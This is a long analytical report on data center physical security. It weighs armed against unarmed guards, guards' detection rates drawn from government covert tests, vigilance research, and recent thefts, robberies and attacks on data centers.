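People who favor stronger protection argue that past incidents are a poor guide because data centers have become more valuable and more controversial. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) puts the price of one Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, at roughly half a million dollars. A rack of these servers can be worth millions, whereas a stolen server used to mean a loss of thousands or tens of thousands. In *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing*, Eddie Sorrells of DSI Security Services says that the main worries early in his 35-year career were things like trespass and theft, and that his worries now include industrial espionage, drones, civil unrest and activism.

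Events in 2026 gave this argument more force. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reported attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. Bloomberg Government reported that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center, and that the FBI had increased its contact with operators. Some former officials and industry insiders suggested moving data centers closer to the level of security at nuclear plants. Security On Screen's *When the Cloud Becomes a Physical Target* cites reporting by the Soufan Center, a security research group, of a rise in online talk and planning about sabotage. In *Data Center Security* (2026), the consulting firm Kroll now counts active assailants and vehicle attacks among the threats operators plan for.

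These are good reasons to review a site's security but weaker reasons to arm its guards. Guards with pistols could not stop a military drone. The Indianapolis shooting happened at a private house, where a data center's guards would not have been posted. Online threats deserve attention, but most people who write them never act on them.

Operators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Kleyman reports a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, in which 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements over the previous one to two years. The most common changes were better surveillance, stricter vetting of vendors and contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls, and did not include arming guards. Sixty-one percent of respondents listed human threats among their top concerns, and 58 percent listed ransomware. "Human threats" included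 insiders, so these respondents were not necessarily worried about gunmen.

### A protester on the fence

*The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers* (Sheprak, 2026) describes protesters who block access roads or try to occupy sites, often without violence. If one of them climbs the fence with a banner, an unarmed guard can tell the protester to leave, keep the building's doors shut, record what happens and call the police. A gun doesn't help with any of these tasks. It could frighten the crowd, and the protester might grab it in a struggle, so the guard's employer would be better off with an unarmed guard in this situation.

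### Copper thieves with a truck

Copper thieves are more likely to target outdoor cable or a construction site than the server floor. In most states, theft alone does not justify shooting, so a patrol guard who finds three people loading cable onto a truck at 3 am can best help by keeping a safe distance, noting the license plate and directing the police.

An armed guard may feel confident enough to approach thieves, which could turn the theft of a few thousand dollars of metal into a gunfight. Deterrence is the better argument for arming guards, since thieves who know that a site has armed patrols could plausibly pick another one. But lights, cameras and a locked vehicle gate might also deter them, without the risk of a shooting.

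### A gunman in the lobby

A gun helps most when someone has already started shooting, because the guard may be the only person able to shoot back before the police arrive. Circuit Magazine describes an attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego on May 18, 2026. Two gunmen walked past the post of Amin Abdullah, an armed guard. Abdullah drew his weapon, went after them from behind and radioed a lockdown code during the gunfight. He and two other men died. The attackers fled and were later found dead nearby. None of the 140 children in classrooms about 15 feet away was reported killed.

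Abdullah's gun and radio probably both saved lives, but one case is not enough to separate their effects or establish what usually happens. *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries During Mass School Shootings* (Peterson, Densley and Erickson, 2021) examined 133 completed and attempted school shootings in the United States between 1980 and 2019. An armed guard was present in about a quarter of them. After adjustment for the schools' locations and characteristics, the death rate was nearly three times as high where an armed guard was present.

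This is weak evidence that armed guards cause deaths. Schools that expect trouble are more likely to hire them, and a shooter who expects armed resistance may bring more powerful weapons. The study also includes only schools where someone carried out or attempted a shooting, so it misses any attack that an armed guard deterred completely. It is still evidence against the idea that an armed guard in the building reliably reduces deaths.

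The results apply only loosely to data centers. A school has hundreds of children in a few corridors, and many school shooters expect to die. A data center lobby may hold a guard and two visitors, and the gunman might be a contractor who has just lost his job. Locked doors separate him from most of the staff. One European operator told the Uptime Institute that its lobby guards sat behind bulletproof glass, and a North American financial company rehearsed lockdowns. Glass protects even a guard in the first week on the job, while an armed guard at an open desk has to recognize the threat and draw before the gunman fires.

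### A trained team

Several attackers with rifles, body armor and a plan would probably beat the armed guards a commercial site is likely to have. One European colocation operator generally kept two guards on duty at each site. Patriot Group International requires armed recruits to be able to complete Virginia's firearms course but only prefers handgun proficiency. Iron Mountain accepts lead officers whose firearms experience comes from outside work. Such guards may be able to handle one violent visitor, but nothing in these job notices suggests that they train to fight as a unit.

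Arming two guards with pistols might slow the attackers briefly, but it might also lead the attackers to shoot the guards before either could raise the alarm. Attackers who only want to shut the site down may never meet a guard. FacilitiesNet's *Vulnerabilities Loom for Data Center Security* notes that substations, transformers and generator yards often have minimal barriers, and that disabling them can take a data center offline without anyone entering the main building.

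An operator that seriously expects such a team needs more guards, heavier weapons and regular practice as a group, as at US nuclear weapons sites. If it can't pay for that, the $84,000 a year it costs to arm one post would be better spent on bullet-resistant glass, stronger doors and better barriers around the power equipment.

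## What a guard can detect

Detection requires a guard to notice something, judge correctly what it is, and report it while someone can still act. A guard who sees a stranger in a corridor and takes him for a contractor has noticed him but judged wrongly. A guard who recognizes an intruder but only mentions him in the end-of-shift report has told others too late for them to act.

*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes an experiment that gives a rough idea of the losses at each step. The researchers showed security camera footage of an alleyway to 84 soldiers who monitored cameras as part of their duties and 87 civilians who had never done so. Viewers had to describe anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. While a group of actors staged a fight, a drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman walked into the background for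 nine seconds. About half the viewers watched a version in which she left a suspicious parcel, and the rest watched one in which she wore a pirate costume.

Of the 87 people who watched the parcel version:

- 76 percent noticed someone in the background
- 45 percent could describe her correctly afterward
- 30 percent described her correctly aloud while they were watching.

All 20 people in a pilot test saw the woman when the researchers told them to look for her, so the picture was clear enough. Some viewers in the main experiment saw her but described her incorrectly, including one who reported a man with a saxophone. Describing two events at once is difficult, which may explain part of the drop from 45 to 30 percent. A camera operator who is already directing a guard to one incident would have the same difficulty with a second.

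### Covert tests at federal buildings

The most useful tests of working contract guards took place at US federal buildings. The Federal Protective Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees about 13,000 contract guards at roughly 2,500 of these buildings. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports 27 covert tests at 14 of them, and *Federal Facility Security* (Marroni 2024) dates the tests to early 2024.

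In each test, an investigator tried to get through visitor screening with one prohibited item in a backpack, either a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife blade. The backpack also held ordinary things such as loose clothing, an umbrella, a towel and pens. Guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests, or 52 percent. The tests took place at 14 buildings, 11 of them in the government's two highest risk levels. The sample covered six of the agency's 11 regions and several guard companies, so one bad contractor is unlikely to explain the result.

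With only 27 tests, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, runs from about 34 to 69 percent. Even that range is probably too narrow, because GAO did not choose the buildings at random. It also tested most of them more than once, so a single weak checkpoint could account for several failures.

The agency's own tests had similar results. It recorded 529 covert tests in fiscal years 2020 through 2023. GAO excluded 41 with unusable records and found that guards had missed the item in about half of the remaining 488. With that many tests, chance would move the result by only four or five percentage points. Poor record-keeping is a bigger concern, because staff sometimes marked similar outcomes as a pass in one test and a fail in another. GAO reported in 2010 that guards had found the item in 18 of 53 agency tests, or 34 percent. Guards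 may have improved since then, but the agency did not adopt a standard kit of test items until 2022, so the later tests may have been easier.

The agency attributed more than 80 percent of failures to "human factor", about 15 percent to training, process or technique, 1 percent to equipment and 0.4 percent to post orders. The "human factor" label is almost no help in deciding what to fix, because it covers problems that need different remedies. GAO read the written accounts of those cases and found equipment problems, which can stop a guard from noticing an item; poor secondary searches, which lead to wrong judgments; and reporting failures, in which guards found the item but did not notify officials.

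Guards who failed a test often received training that did not address the failure. For example, some who missed a simulated bomb received training on screening sensitive areas of the body. In May 2026, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open, including one that the agency match training to the cause of each failure.

These guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the same four years, or about 14 per guard per year. They also stopped armed attacks at federal sites in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Nobody knows how many items they missed, because undetected items aren't recorded.

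Ordinary inspections find far fewer problems than covert tests do. Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* describes an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who reviewed 258 post visits at which inspectors had found problems. Guards lacked knowledge of operating procedures in 218 of those visits. One guard did not report a bomb threat to the emergency dispatch center, and another told a visitor to leave his gun in the bushes. The department replied that visits with problems made up less than 1 percent of the total, which is a fair reason not to treat these guards as typical. But guards at the same agency missed about half of the covert test items, so a client who relies on post inspections could badly overestimate what its guards detect.

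### The audit of veterans' medical facilities

GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports worse results at medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Investigators carried a backpack containing a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into 30 facilities, and staff missed it every time. But the VA relies mainly on its own armed police. It has more than 4,300 officers, security specialists and investigators and only about 800 contract guards, so the audit is not a second measurement of contract guards' performance.

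It is more useful for showing where detection fails. Twenty-eight of the 30 facilities had no metal detectors, and guards could not see a knife inside a backpack. Of the remaining two, one was not using its detector. At the other, the detector went off, but staff did not question the investigator.

In a second test, an investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes drinking from a bottle labeled as vodka. Staff failed to confront the investigator in 25 of 26 attempts. Police or guards were nearby in eight of the attempts, and investigators saw no security staff in nine. The failures near security staff are hard to interpret because an officer may not have noticed, thought the bottle was a joke, or decided to leave a troubled veteran alone.

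The investigators also tried to enter nonpublic areas at 16 facilities and succeeded at eight. Locked doors stopped them at five. A locked door works just as well at 4 am or with a new guard on duty, so operators should use guards for decisions that require human judgment.

### From bag screening to a data center gate

The federal detection rate applies best to the screening point at a data center's server floor. A guard there, like the federal guards, has to find a small object among harmless ones while people wait. A disk drive in a bag of tools could be as hard to spot as a multi-tool in a backpack.

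Evidence from federal buildings applies less well to a data center's vehicle gate. Federal buildings admit the public, and guards there search for items that could be anywhere in a bag. A guard at the gate mostly checks people against an approved list, which should be easier because a name is either on the list or not. Data center guards also see fewer visitors, so they can spend longer on each one.

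Other differences favor the federal guards. They find a prohibited item about once a month on average, while a data center guard may never knowingly meet an impostor. A baton is also easy to recognize once found, whereas a false work order can look exactly like a real one.

The true rate at a data center gate could therefore be well above or below 52 percent. The federal results are still a good reason to distrust a security company that claims near-perfect detection without evidence from covert tests.

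### Why attention fades

Almost everyone finds it difficult to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Psychologists call the drop in performance over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces its study to experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watched or listened for brief signals and missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

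In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second pause every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline. Swapping a camera operator with a patrol guard every half hour might have a similar effect at almost no cost, as long as someone is always watching the screens.

The cause of the decline is still in dispute. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes two main groups of theories: overload theories, in which watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, and underload theories, in which it is so undemanding that the mind wanders. Taking breaks from watching makes sense under both.

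The laboratory results do not fully apply to every camera room. In the study by Näsholm and colleagues, people who watched for 43 minutes were not significantly more likely to miss the woman in the background than people who watched for two. The fight may have regained bored viewers' attention just before she appeared. Experience did not help significantly either, although the soldiers had an average of about 250 hours of camera monitoring.

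Night work adds sleepiness to boredom. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* found that petrochemical control room operators grew steadily sleepier through the night shift, with sleepiness peaking in the second half. Long shifts make this worse. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* cites a research review that found twice the risk of incidents on 12-hour shifts as on eight-hour shifts, with the night shift a particular concern. The Atlanta job described earlier includes two consecutive 12-hour night shifts. Longer shifts do mean fewer handovers, which are also risky.

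### Why guards miss rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when fully awake. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated luggage. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

A searcher might miss more targets because they have become harder to tell apart from other objects (lower sensitivity) or because the searcher now wants more evidence before raising an alarm (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations toward answering "nothing there". Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable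 from zero.

Suppose a guard misses 7 percent of real threats and wrongly suspects 7 percent of harmless people. If threats become rare and the guard's miss rate rises to 30 percent with no change in sensitivity, then under the standard model the rate of false suspicions falls to about 0.8 percent. Visitors and managers will probably think the guard has improved, because the guard now bothers far fewer visitors.

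Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the low-prevalence effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce.

The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for guards. The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and guards rarely find out. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. In one face-matching experiment, rarity increased misses only when people received feedback, so rarity alone may do less harm to identity checks than to searches. But the figures could also understate the problem, because most of the studies made targets appear 2 to 5 percent of the time, and real intruders at a data center are much rarer.

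In the same research, a short burst of searches with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets, and they remained so in later searches where targets were rare. A data center could copy this by running a few drills at the start of a shift, in which colleagues present false badges or bad paperwork and immediately tell the guard the result.

### Camera walls and nuisance alarms

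A control room operator usually has far more cameras than anyone can watch. *Looking for trouble* cites a survey of 11 control rooms that had 27 to 520 cameras per operator. In earlier experiments, observers detected 83 or 84 percent of targets when watching four or nine monitors, but only 64 percent when watching 16.

Suppose an operator looks at 200 cameras one at a time for five seconds each. A full round takes 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. If an intruder is visible on one camera for nine seconds, the chance that the operator is looking at that camera during any part of those nine seconds is

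(9 + 5) ÷ 1,000 = 1.4 percent.

A real operator would look at the fence more often than at an empty storeroom, and might notice movement on another screen. But the example shows why watching screens unaided works badly. That is why Microsoft's system brings up the right camera when a door alarm goes off, so the operator only has to judge what it shows.

The operator's judgment suffers if most alarms are harmless. If each of the 200 cameras produces one nuisance alert a day, the operator gets about 67 in an eight-hour shift, and checking them at two minutes each takes more than two hours. Over a year the site has 73,000 nuisance alerts. If it also has one real intrusion, an operator who dismisses every alert without looking will be right 99.999 percent of the time.

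Operators are likely to drift toward that habit. Klein and Feltmate describe evidence that people start a watch by reporting too many signals, then gradually reduce their responses to the rate at which real signals occur. At a data center, that rate is close to zero. Reducing nuisance alerts by 90 percent, such as by fixing latches and trimming branches, would still leave 7,300 a year, but it would cut the checking time to about 13 minutes a shift, giving the operator a reasonable chance to check each alert properly.

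### Three checks in a row

Operators do not rely on one guard. A visitor may have to pass the gate, the lobby and the server floor, and an intruder has to get past all three. If each check misses 48 percent of intruders, as the federal guards missed 13 of 27 items, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss is

0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 11 percent.

Three mediocre checks would then catch 89 percent of intruders. But this result depends heavily on the starting figure: across the 95 percent interval for the federal tests, the three checks together could catch anywhere from 71 to 97 percent.

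Independence is a bigger problem. The three checks often share a cause of failure, such as a false approval in the visitor system that all three guards consult. Suppose one intruder in five has such an approval and passes every check. For each check to miss 48 percent overall, it must miss 35 percent of the other intruders. The chance that all three miss is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35³ = 23 percent,

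about twice the independent figure. If the checks always failed together, the second and third would add nothing and the miss rate would stay at 48 percent.

Checks that use different information are worth more than repeated checks of the same badge. For example, the lobby guard could call the visitor's supposed host at a number from the company directory. Fatigue and short staffing can also cause several checks to fail together, because they may affect every post on the same night.

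A guard who turns away a suspicious visitor without reporting it has prevented one attempt, but the visitor can come back. With an 11 percent chance of getting through each time, someone who made ten separate attempts would have a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A shared record of refused visitors would reduce those odds.

### What a guard is likely to notice

Guards are best at detecting events that are visible, out of place and likely to set off an alarm. The sorting below is a judgment based on how each event would come to a guard's attention, not on measured detection rates.

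| Event | Likely to notice? | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forced door | Yes, if the door has an alarm | Judging, if that door often gives nuisance alarms |
| Unknown vehicle at the gate | Yes | Judging, if the driver has convincing paperwork |
| Cut fence | Yes, but perhaps hours later | Reporting in time |
| Server leaving without proper approval | Sometimes | Judging |
| Badged person misusing access | Rarely | Judging |
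| Small device brought in or left behind | Rarely | Noticing |
| Data leaving by network | Almost never | Noticing |

A guard can easily recognize a cut fence but may find it too late. If the fence has no sensor and a guard patrols it every two hours, the guard will find a cut an average of one hour after someone makes it, and the intruder may have left by then. A fence sensor would reduce the delay to the time it takes to confirm an alarm.

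A badged person who misuses access is much harder to detect. Suppose a technician with valid approval opens another customer's rack. The access system shows an authorized entry, and the camera shows a technician working on a server. To notice the misuse, the guard would have to know which rack the work order covers and compare it with the one on the screen.

Small devices are hard for guards to detect because data centers are full of small electronic parts. A metal detector responds to a harmless cable as well as to a stolen drive, so the guard still has to decide whether an object belongs there. Random searches and equipment lists help, but most guards lack the technical knowledge to identify an unfamiliar part.

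A guard cannot see data being copied over the network. The thief may be thousands of miles away, and the building looks the same as usual. The operator's or customer's cybersecurity staff have to detect this kind of theft. A company that mainly fears losing customer records or AI models over the internet would gain very little from hiring more guards.

### Penetration tests at data centers

Some companies hire outsiders to try to get into their buildings. *Bugs in the data center* (Korolov, 2022) describes a test that NetSPI, a security firm, ran for a company that owned several colocation sites. The testers breached the physical security of one site in less than a week, although its doors had retina scanners.

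One successful break-in by testers does not show how often guards fail to stop them. Testing firms have a good commercial reason to publicize the jobs where they got in, and a client whose guards caught the testers has little reason to tell a reporter.

Physical tests also seem uncommon. Chris Tallerico of ZBeta, a security consulting firm, told ASIS International that in his experience the cybersecurity side was "at least 20 to one" better than the physical side at planning and running such exercises. His firm sells security services, so he may benefit if clients think they do too little.

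An operator needs many tests to get a reliable detection rate for its own guards. If the true rate is around 50 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 tests. A single site that ran one test a month would need eight years, and many of its guards would have left by then. A company with 400 sites could run enough tests in a year by testing a quarter of its sites once each. The largest clients could therefore measure detection across their sites with little testing at each one, but a small colocation company would have to use its tests to find specific weaknesses instead.

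### Cameras, software and robots as substitutes

Software has an advantage over guards at watching screens because it does not get bored or sleepy and can process every camera at once. Using it in place of guards could save up to about $306,000 a year for each round-the-clock post, by the earlier estimate. McErlaine reported that many clients have already cut guards this way.

Most smart surveillance systems still leave the decision to a person. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a British survey, found that 55 of 69 systems were mainly meant to trigger a human response. Railways and bridges are very different from data centers, but the division of work is similar. A system flags a person or a movement, and someone in a control room decides what it means.

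*See No Evil* (Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, 2017) concluded that intelligent surveillance tools could support camera operators but did not replace them entirely. But AI models have become much better at interpreting images since then, and software may soon make many routine judgments, such as whether the person holding a door open is a technician with a cart. It could also compare a work order with the rack someone has opened, which few guards have time to do.

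However, automated checks can all fail from the same cause. At a site with 50 guards, one guard's mistake affects one post, but a software fault could disable every camera at once. A false entry in the approval database could also get someone past an automatic gate as easily as past a guard. An operator that replaces all its guards with one system loses the benefit of having several independent checks.

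A patrol robot is essentially a set of cameras and sensors on wheels. It can patrol a fence line all night without tiring and may record more detail than a guard would. But if it detects an open door, someone still has to check inside. Frequent nuisance alerts also add to the control room's workload.

The case for replacing guards is therefore strongest at posts where they only watch screens. It is weaker at the lobby and loading dock, where they also have to question people and inspect equipment. An operator considering replacement could run the same covert tests on the guards and the proposed system, and count missed intruders and nuisance alerts for both.

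## What a guard can stop

Noticing an intruder protects a data center only if someone then gets in the intruder's way. People often use "stop" to mean any of four results. Deterring intruders means persuading them not to try, or to give up soon after starting. Delaying them means making the job take longer. Interrupting them means that police or guards reach them before the job is finished. Defeating them means ending the attempt by arrest, by force or by driving them away.

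Police can interrupt a crime without catching everyone involved. One night at the end of July 2026, five thieves entered a data center construction site in Sterling, Virginia, and loaded copper wire worth over $100,000 onto a truck. According to FOX 5 DC's *3 arrested, 2 wanted for $100k copper heist at data center* (2026), sheriff's deputies arrived while the thieves were still there. The thieves drove off and crashed. The deputies recovered the copper and arrested three men, but the other two escaped. FOX 5 DC did not report who raised the alarm, so it is unclear whether a guard played a part.

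### The timing test

Under the timing test introduced earlier, the clock starts at detection and police have to arrive before the intruder finishes. The guard's part is to assess the alarm and call the police. In a hypothetical case, the guard takes 2 minutes to assess the alarm and 1 minute to call, and the police take 10 minutes to arrive, which puts them on site 13 minutes after detection. A thief who needs 20 minutes from detection to load a truck will still be there, but an attacker who needs only 6 will have finished 7 minutes before the police arrive.

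The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Police reach the thief | Police reach the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes early | 7 minutes late |
| Guard assesses the alarm in 30 seconds | 8.5 minutes early | 5.5 minutes late |
| Guard detects the intruder 5 minutes sooner | 12 minutes early | 2 minutes late |
| Guard takes 10 minutes to assess the alarm | 1 minute late | 15 minutes late |
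| Locked inner doors add 8 minutes | 15 minutes early | 1 minute early |
| Police take 20 minutes to arrive | 3 minutes late | 17 minutes late |

An unarmed guard mainly affects how soon the response begins and how long it takes to assess the alarm and call the police. Even a perfect guard can save only 3 minutes on the assessment and the call, while one who ignores the alarm can delay the response all night. The guard has less effect on how long the intruder needs, though refusing to open a gate or locking a door can add some time. Only stronger doors would lengthen the 6-minute attack enough for police to interrupt it.

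On a large campus, a guard can save the police time by meeting them at the gate and directing them to the right building. Many new campuses are in rural areas, where police could easily take more than 10 minutes to arrive.

Average times can be misleading. Suppose police take 10 minutes on three nights out of four and 25 minutes on the fourth. The average total is 16.75 minutes, but a thief who needs 20 minutes still gets away on one night in four. The guard also has to detect the thief. At the 52 percent detection rate from the federal covert tests, the overall chance of interrupting the theft would be 39 percent.

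### Deterrence

A guard who deters a thief avoids the timing problem. These successes are hard to count because a thief who sees a guard and drives on leaves no record.

A guard's presence can change what an intruder does. New Zealand Police's *Avondale burglar cops a trip to court* (2026) describes a suspected burglar at a vacant property in Auckland who was scared off by an on-site guard. The guard had called the police at about 2:10 am, and a police dog found the man after he thought he had got away. The property was not a data center, and police forces tend to publicize cases that end well.

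Deterrence should be weaker when there is more to steal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief regards getting caught as a loss of $100,000, and that a guard raises the chance of getting caught from 5 to 30 percent. A theft is then worth attempting if

chance of escape × value of the goods > chance of getting caught × $100,000.

The thief needs to make about $5,300 from the goods if there is no guard and about $43,000 if there is one. A guard might therefore deter someone from stealing a few tools but not from stealing AI servers. A $500,000 server would still be worth stealing if the thief could sell it for $50,000.

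Some of the thieves who stay away will steal from another site instead. The Chicago company C I Host, which rented space for customers' servers, suffered four break-ins in just over two years, according to Miner (2007) in the Chicago Reader. At a competing Equinix site in the city, guards checked any car that parked beside the building for more than five minutes. One C I Host customer believed that Equinix would charge him two to four times as much. The difference in security may have led thieves to choose C I Host over Equinix, although they could have had other reasons.

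### Trespassers and protesters

The least dangerous intruders are lost drivers and people taking a shortcut. A guard can usually deal with them alone by walking over, explaining that the site is private and watching them leave, so the police response time doesn't matter.

Protesters have usually decided in advance not to leave when a guard asks. On April 24, 2026, dozens of people gathered at the construction site of Project Blue, a data center south of Tucson, Arizona, and several times stood in front of construction vehicles to keep them from leaving (AZ Luminaria, 2026). Five sheriff's cars arrived, and deputies pushed the protesters aside to let the trucks out. The article doesn't mention any guards. A guard could have recorded the blockade and held the trucks back for everyone's safety, but would have taken a serious legal risk by pushing anyone.

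Arrest counts are a poor measure of how often protesters try to enter data centers. Tom's Hardware (2026) cited a count of 37 people arrested that year over their opposition to data centers. Its examples were a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke a few seconds over the time limit and a teacher in Kansas who clapped, both at public meetings away from any guard's post.

A large crowd that intends to get in is much harder to stop. ASIS International's *Activists Attempting to Storm Beagle Research Facility Were Met with Rubber Bullets* reports that about 1,000 activists gathered at Ridglan Farms, a beagle research facility in Wisconsin, on April 18, 2026, a day earlier than planned. The farm had added barricades after a break-in the month before. The county sheriff said that 300 to 400 of the activists were violently trying to break in. Officers arrested about 25 people.

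The sheriff had set aside areas for peaceful protest, so he evidently expected a crowd. Police who are already at the fence can respond as soon as people start to climb it, instead of taking 10 minutes to arrive. A data center's guards can help most by telling police about a planned protest days in advance. Once several hundred people reach the fence, two guards at a gate can do little except lock up and stay out of the way.

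### Metal and hardware thieves

Thieves stole from a data center construction site in Culpeper County, Virginia, three times within a month. Potomac Local News' *Culpeper sheriff seeks help identifying two suspects* (2026) reported that they took copper piping worth more than $200,000 on the night of September 22. They returned on October 18 for a large number of power tools, and again on October 21, after the site had installed new cameras. Cameras recorded two masked men on both October visits but neither deterred nor interrupted them. The sheriff was still asking the public to identify the men after the third theft.

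The article does not mention a guard, and there may not have been one. A guard on site from 8 pm to 6 am every night would cost about $128,000 a year at the bill rate of $35 an hour estimated earlier. The copper was worth more than that, so preventing one such theft every 18 months or so would cover the cost. Loading that much heavy pipe probably took a while, so if a guard had called the police, they would have had a good chance of arriving before the thieves left.

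A guard's report helped police arrest two people suspected of burgling an Auckland business in December 2025. New Zealand Police's *Burglars no match for security* (2025) says the guard reported a possible burglary at about 12:40 am and described the people and their vehicle in detail. The pair fled before officers arrived, but the description let officers stop them at a nearby service station and arrest them. In the Culpeper thefts, by contrast, investigators had pictures of two men in masks and gloves.

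Detectives rather than guards ended another series of thefts. WTOP's *3 Maryland men charged with stealing millions in copper materials* (2025) describes an eight-month investigation of $3 million in losses at construction sites, mostly in Loudoun County, Virginia. The sheriff linked the three men to an international organized crime group. The article does not report how many of the sites were data centers, though the county has many. A guard's log of license plates and times could help this kind of investigation.

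Site guards cannot protect equipment that has not reached the site. In June 2026, investigators near Chicago recovered $1.3 million of data center goods from two trailers, Fortune (2026) reported. The goods included copper wire reported stolen in Alabama and equipment reported stolen in Florida. In California, thieves took shipments of AI hardware that had security escorts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*.

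Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cited experts who thought thieves had taken over $100 million of AI data center components since June. An operator worried about such losses should work out how much of its equipment is at risk in transit before it pays for more guards at the building.

### Armed robbers

In late 2007, robbers attacked data centers in Chicago and London within about two months of each other. On October 2, at least two masked robbers beat the only employee on duty at C I Host's Chicago site and held him for two hours while they stole about 20 servers. Christopher Faulkner, the company's chief executive, said a guard from an outside security company was not at his post, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*. About three months later, police had made no arrests.

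The value of the stolen equipment was modest. Police put it at $15,000, according to Data Center Knowledge, while Faulkner estimated that replacing the equipment would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

On December 6, a gang posing as police officers robbed a Verizon Business data center near King's Cross in London. Security staff believed the men were real officers. The Register's *Police launch hunt for bogus bobbies* (2007) reported that the gang arrived at about 9 pm and tied up the staff, and that the real police were called just after 10 pm. One of the five staff needed treatment for shock, but nobody was physically hurt.

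The gang took equipment worth £5 million, according to Sky News' *Ex-convict reveals how he pulled off Ocean's Eleven-style £5m Verizon heist* (2022). Police caught the ringleader, Terry Ellis, nine months later, and he and another man received 10-year sentences. Ellis says the police reached the building six minutes after the gang left. He may have embellished the story over the years, but it roughly fits the time of the call.

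Slow police response was probably not the main problem in either city. The table applies the 13-minute figure from the invented example to these two robberies and to a 2005 burglary, possibly seven hours long, at the same Chicago site.

| Crime | Approximate time the intruders needed | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago burglary, 2005 | 7 hours | 6 hours 47 minutes after the start |
| Chicago robbery, 2007 | 2 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes after the start |
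| London robbery, 2007 | 1 hour | 47 minutes after the start |

In each case, the police would have had plenty of time to arrive even if someone had raised the alarm only halfway through. A guard at his post in Chicago might have done so, but he might also have become a second hostage, so someone away from the site needs to check on the guards.

If a guard must check in with a monitoring center every half hour, and the center calls the police as soon as the guard misses a check, police would arrive within 41 minutes of robbers overpowering the guard, using the same times for the police call and journey. The center also has to know that it is the guard who is answering. An agreed code word might have exposed Ellis, who says that he reassured an outside security company himself when it phoned during the London robbery.

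Police arriving during a robbery can endanger hostages, so interrupting it is not always the best outcome. After the Chicago robbery, Faulkner trained his employees to "fully cooperate" with intruders, which is sensible advice for an unarmed guard too. He also replaced the outside security company with an armed guard employed directly by C I Host, but said he did not know whether an armed guard could have stopped the robbers.

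Faulkner saw the robbery as a warning of more to come. William DiBella, then president of the data center association AFCOM, thought robberies were unlikely to become a trend. DiBella seems to have been right for many years, since people still cite the two 2007 cases. But he was relying partly on data centers being unattractive targets for robbers, and the price of AI servers has made them more attractive.

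### A lone bomber

In 2021, Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan, plotted to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. A member of the public saw his posts on an internet forum and told the FBI, according to Gizmodo Australia, and no guard at the site had to deal with him.

The rest of the case took place in Texas. According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, Pendley told a confidential source about his plan in January. The source later introduced him to an undercover FBI employee who pretended to sell explosives. On April 8, the employee gave Pendley harmless devices, and agents arrested him after he put them in his car. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to 10 years in October.

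The investigators therefore knew of the plan about three months before the arrest. If the first warning had come when a bomber reached the data center's gate, the guard might have had a minute or two to respond. Police would have arrived too late even if the guard had called them. Strong vehicle barriers far from the building could have limited the damage, and a guard could have moved people away.

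Guards can help give early warning by reporting people who repeatedly watch or photograph a site. Nearly all of these people will turn out to be harmless, so guards need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. Pendley's case doesn't show that such reports work, because the decisive information came from what he wrote and said elsewhere.

### A state's trained team and drones

There appears to be no public record of a foreign state sending a trained team to attack a commercial data center in the United States, so any judgment about how contract guards would perform against one is speculative. The 6-minute attacker in the timing example is probably a fair model of such a team, because a trained team would plan to finish before the police arrived. Unarmed guards could try to raise the alarm and get staff behind locked doors.

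In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The company said the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water used to fight fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Amazon expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

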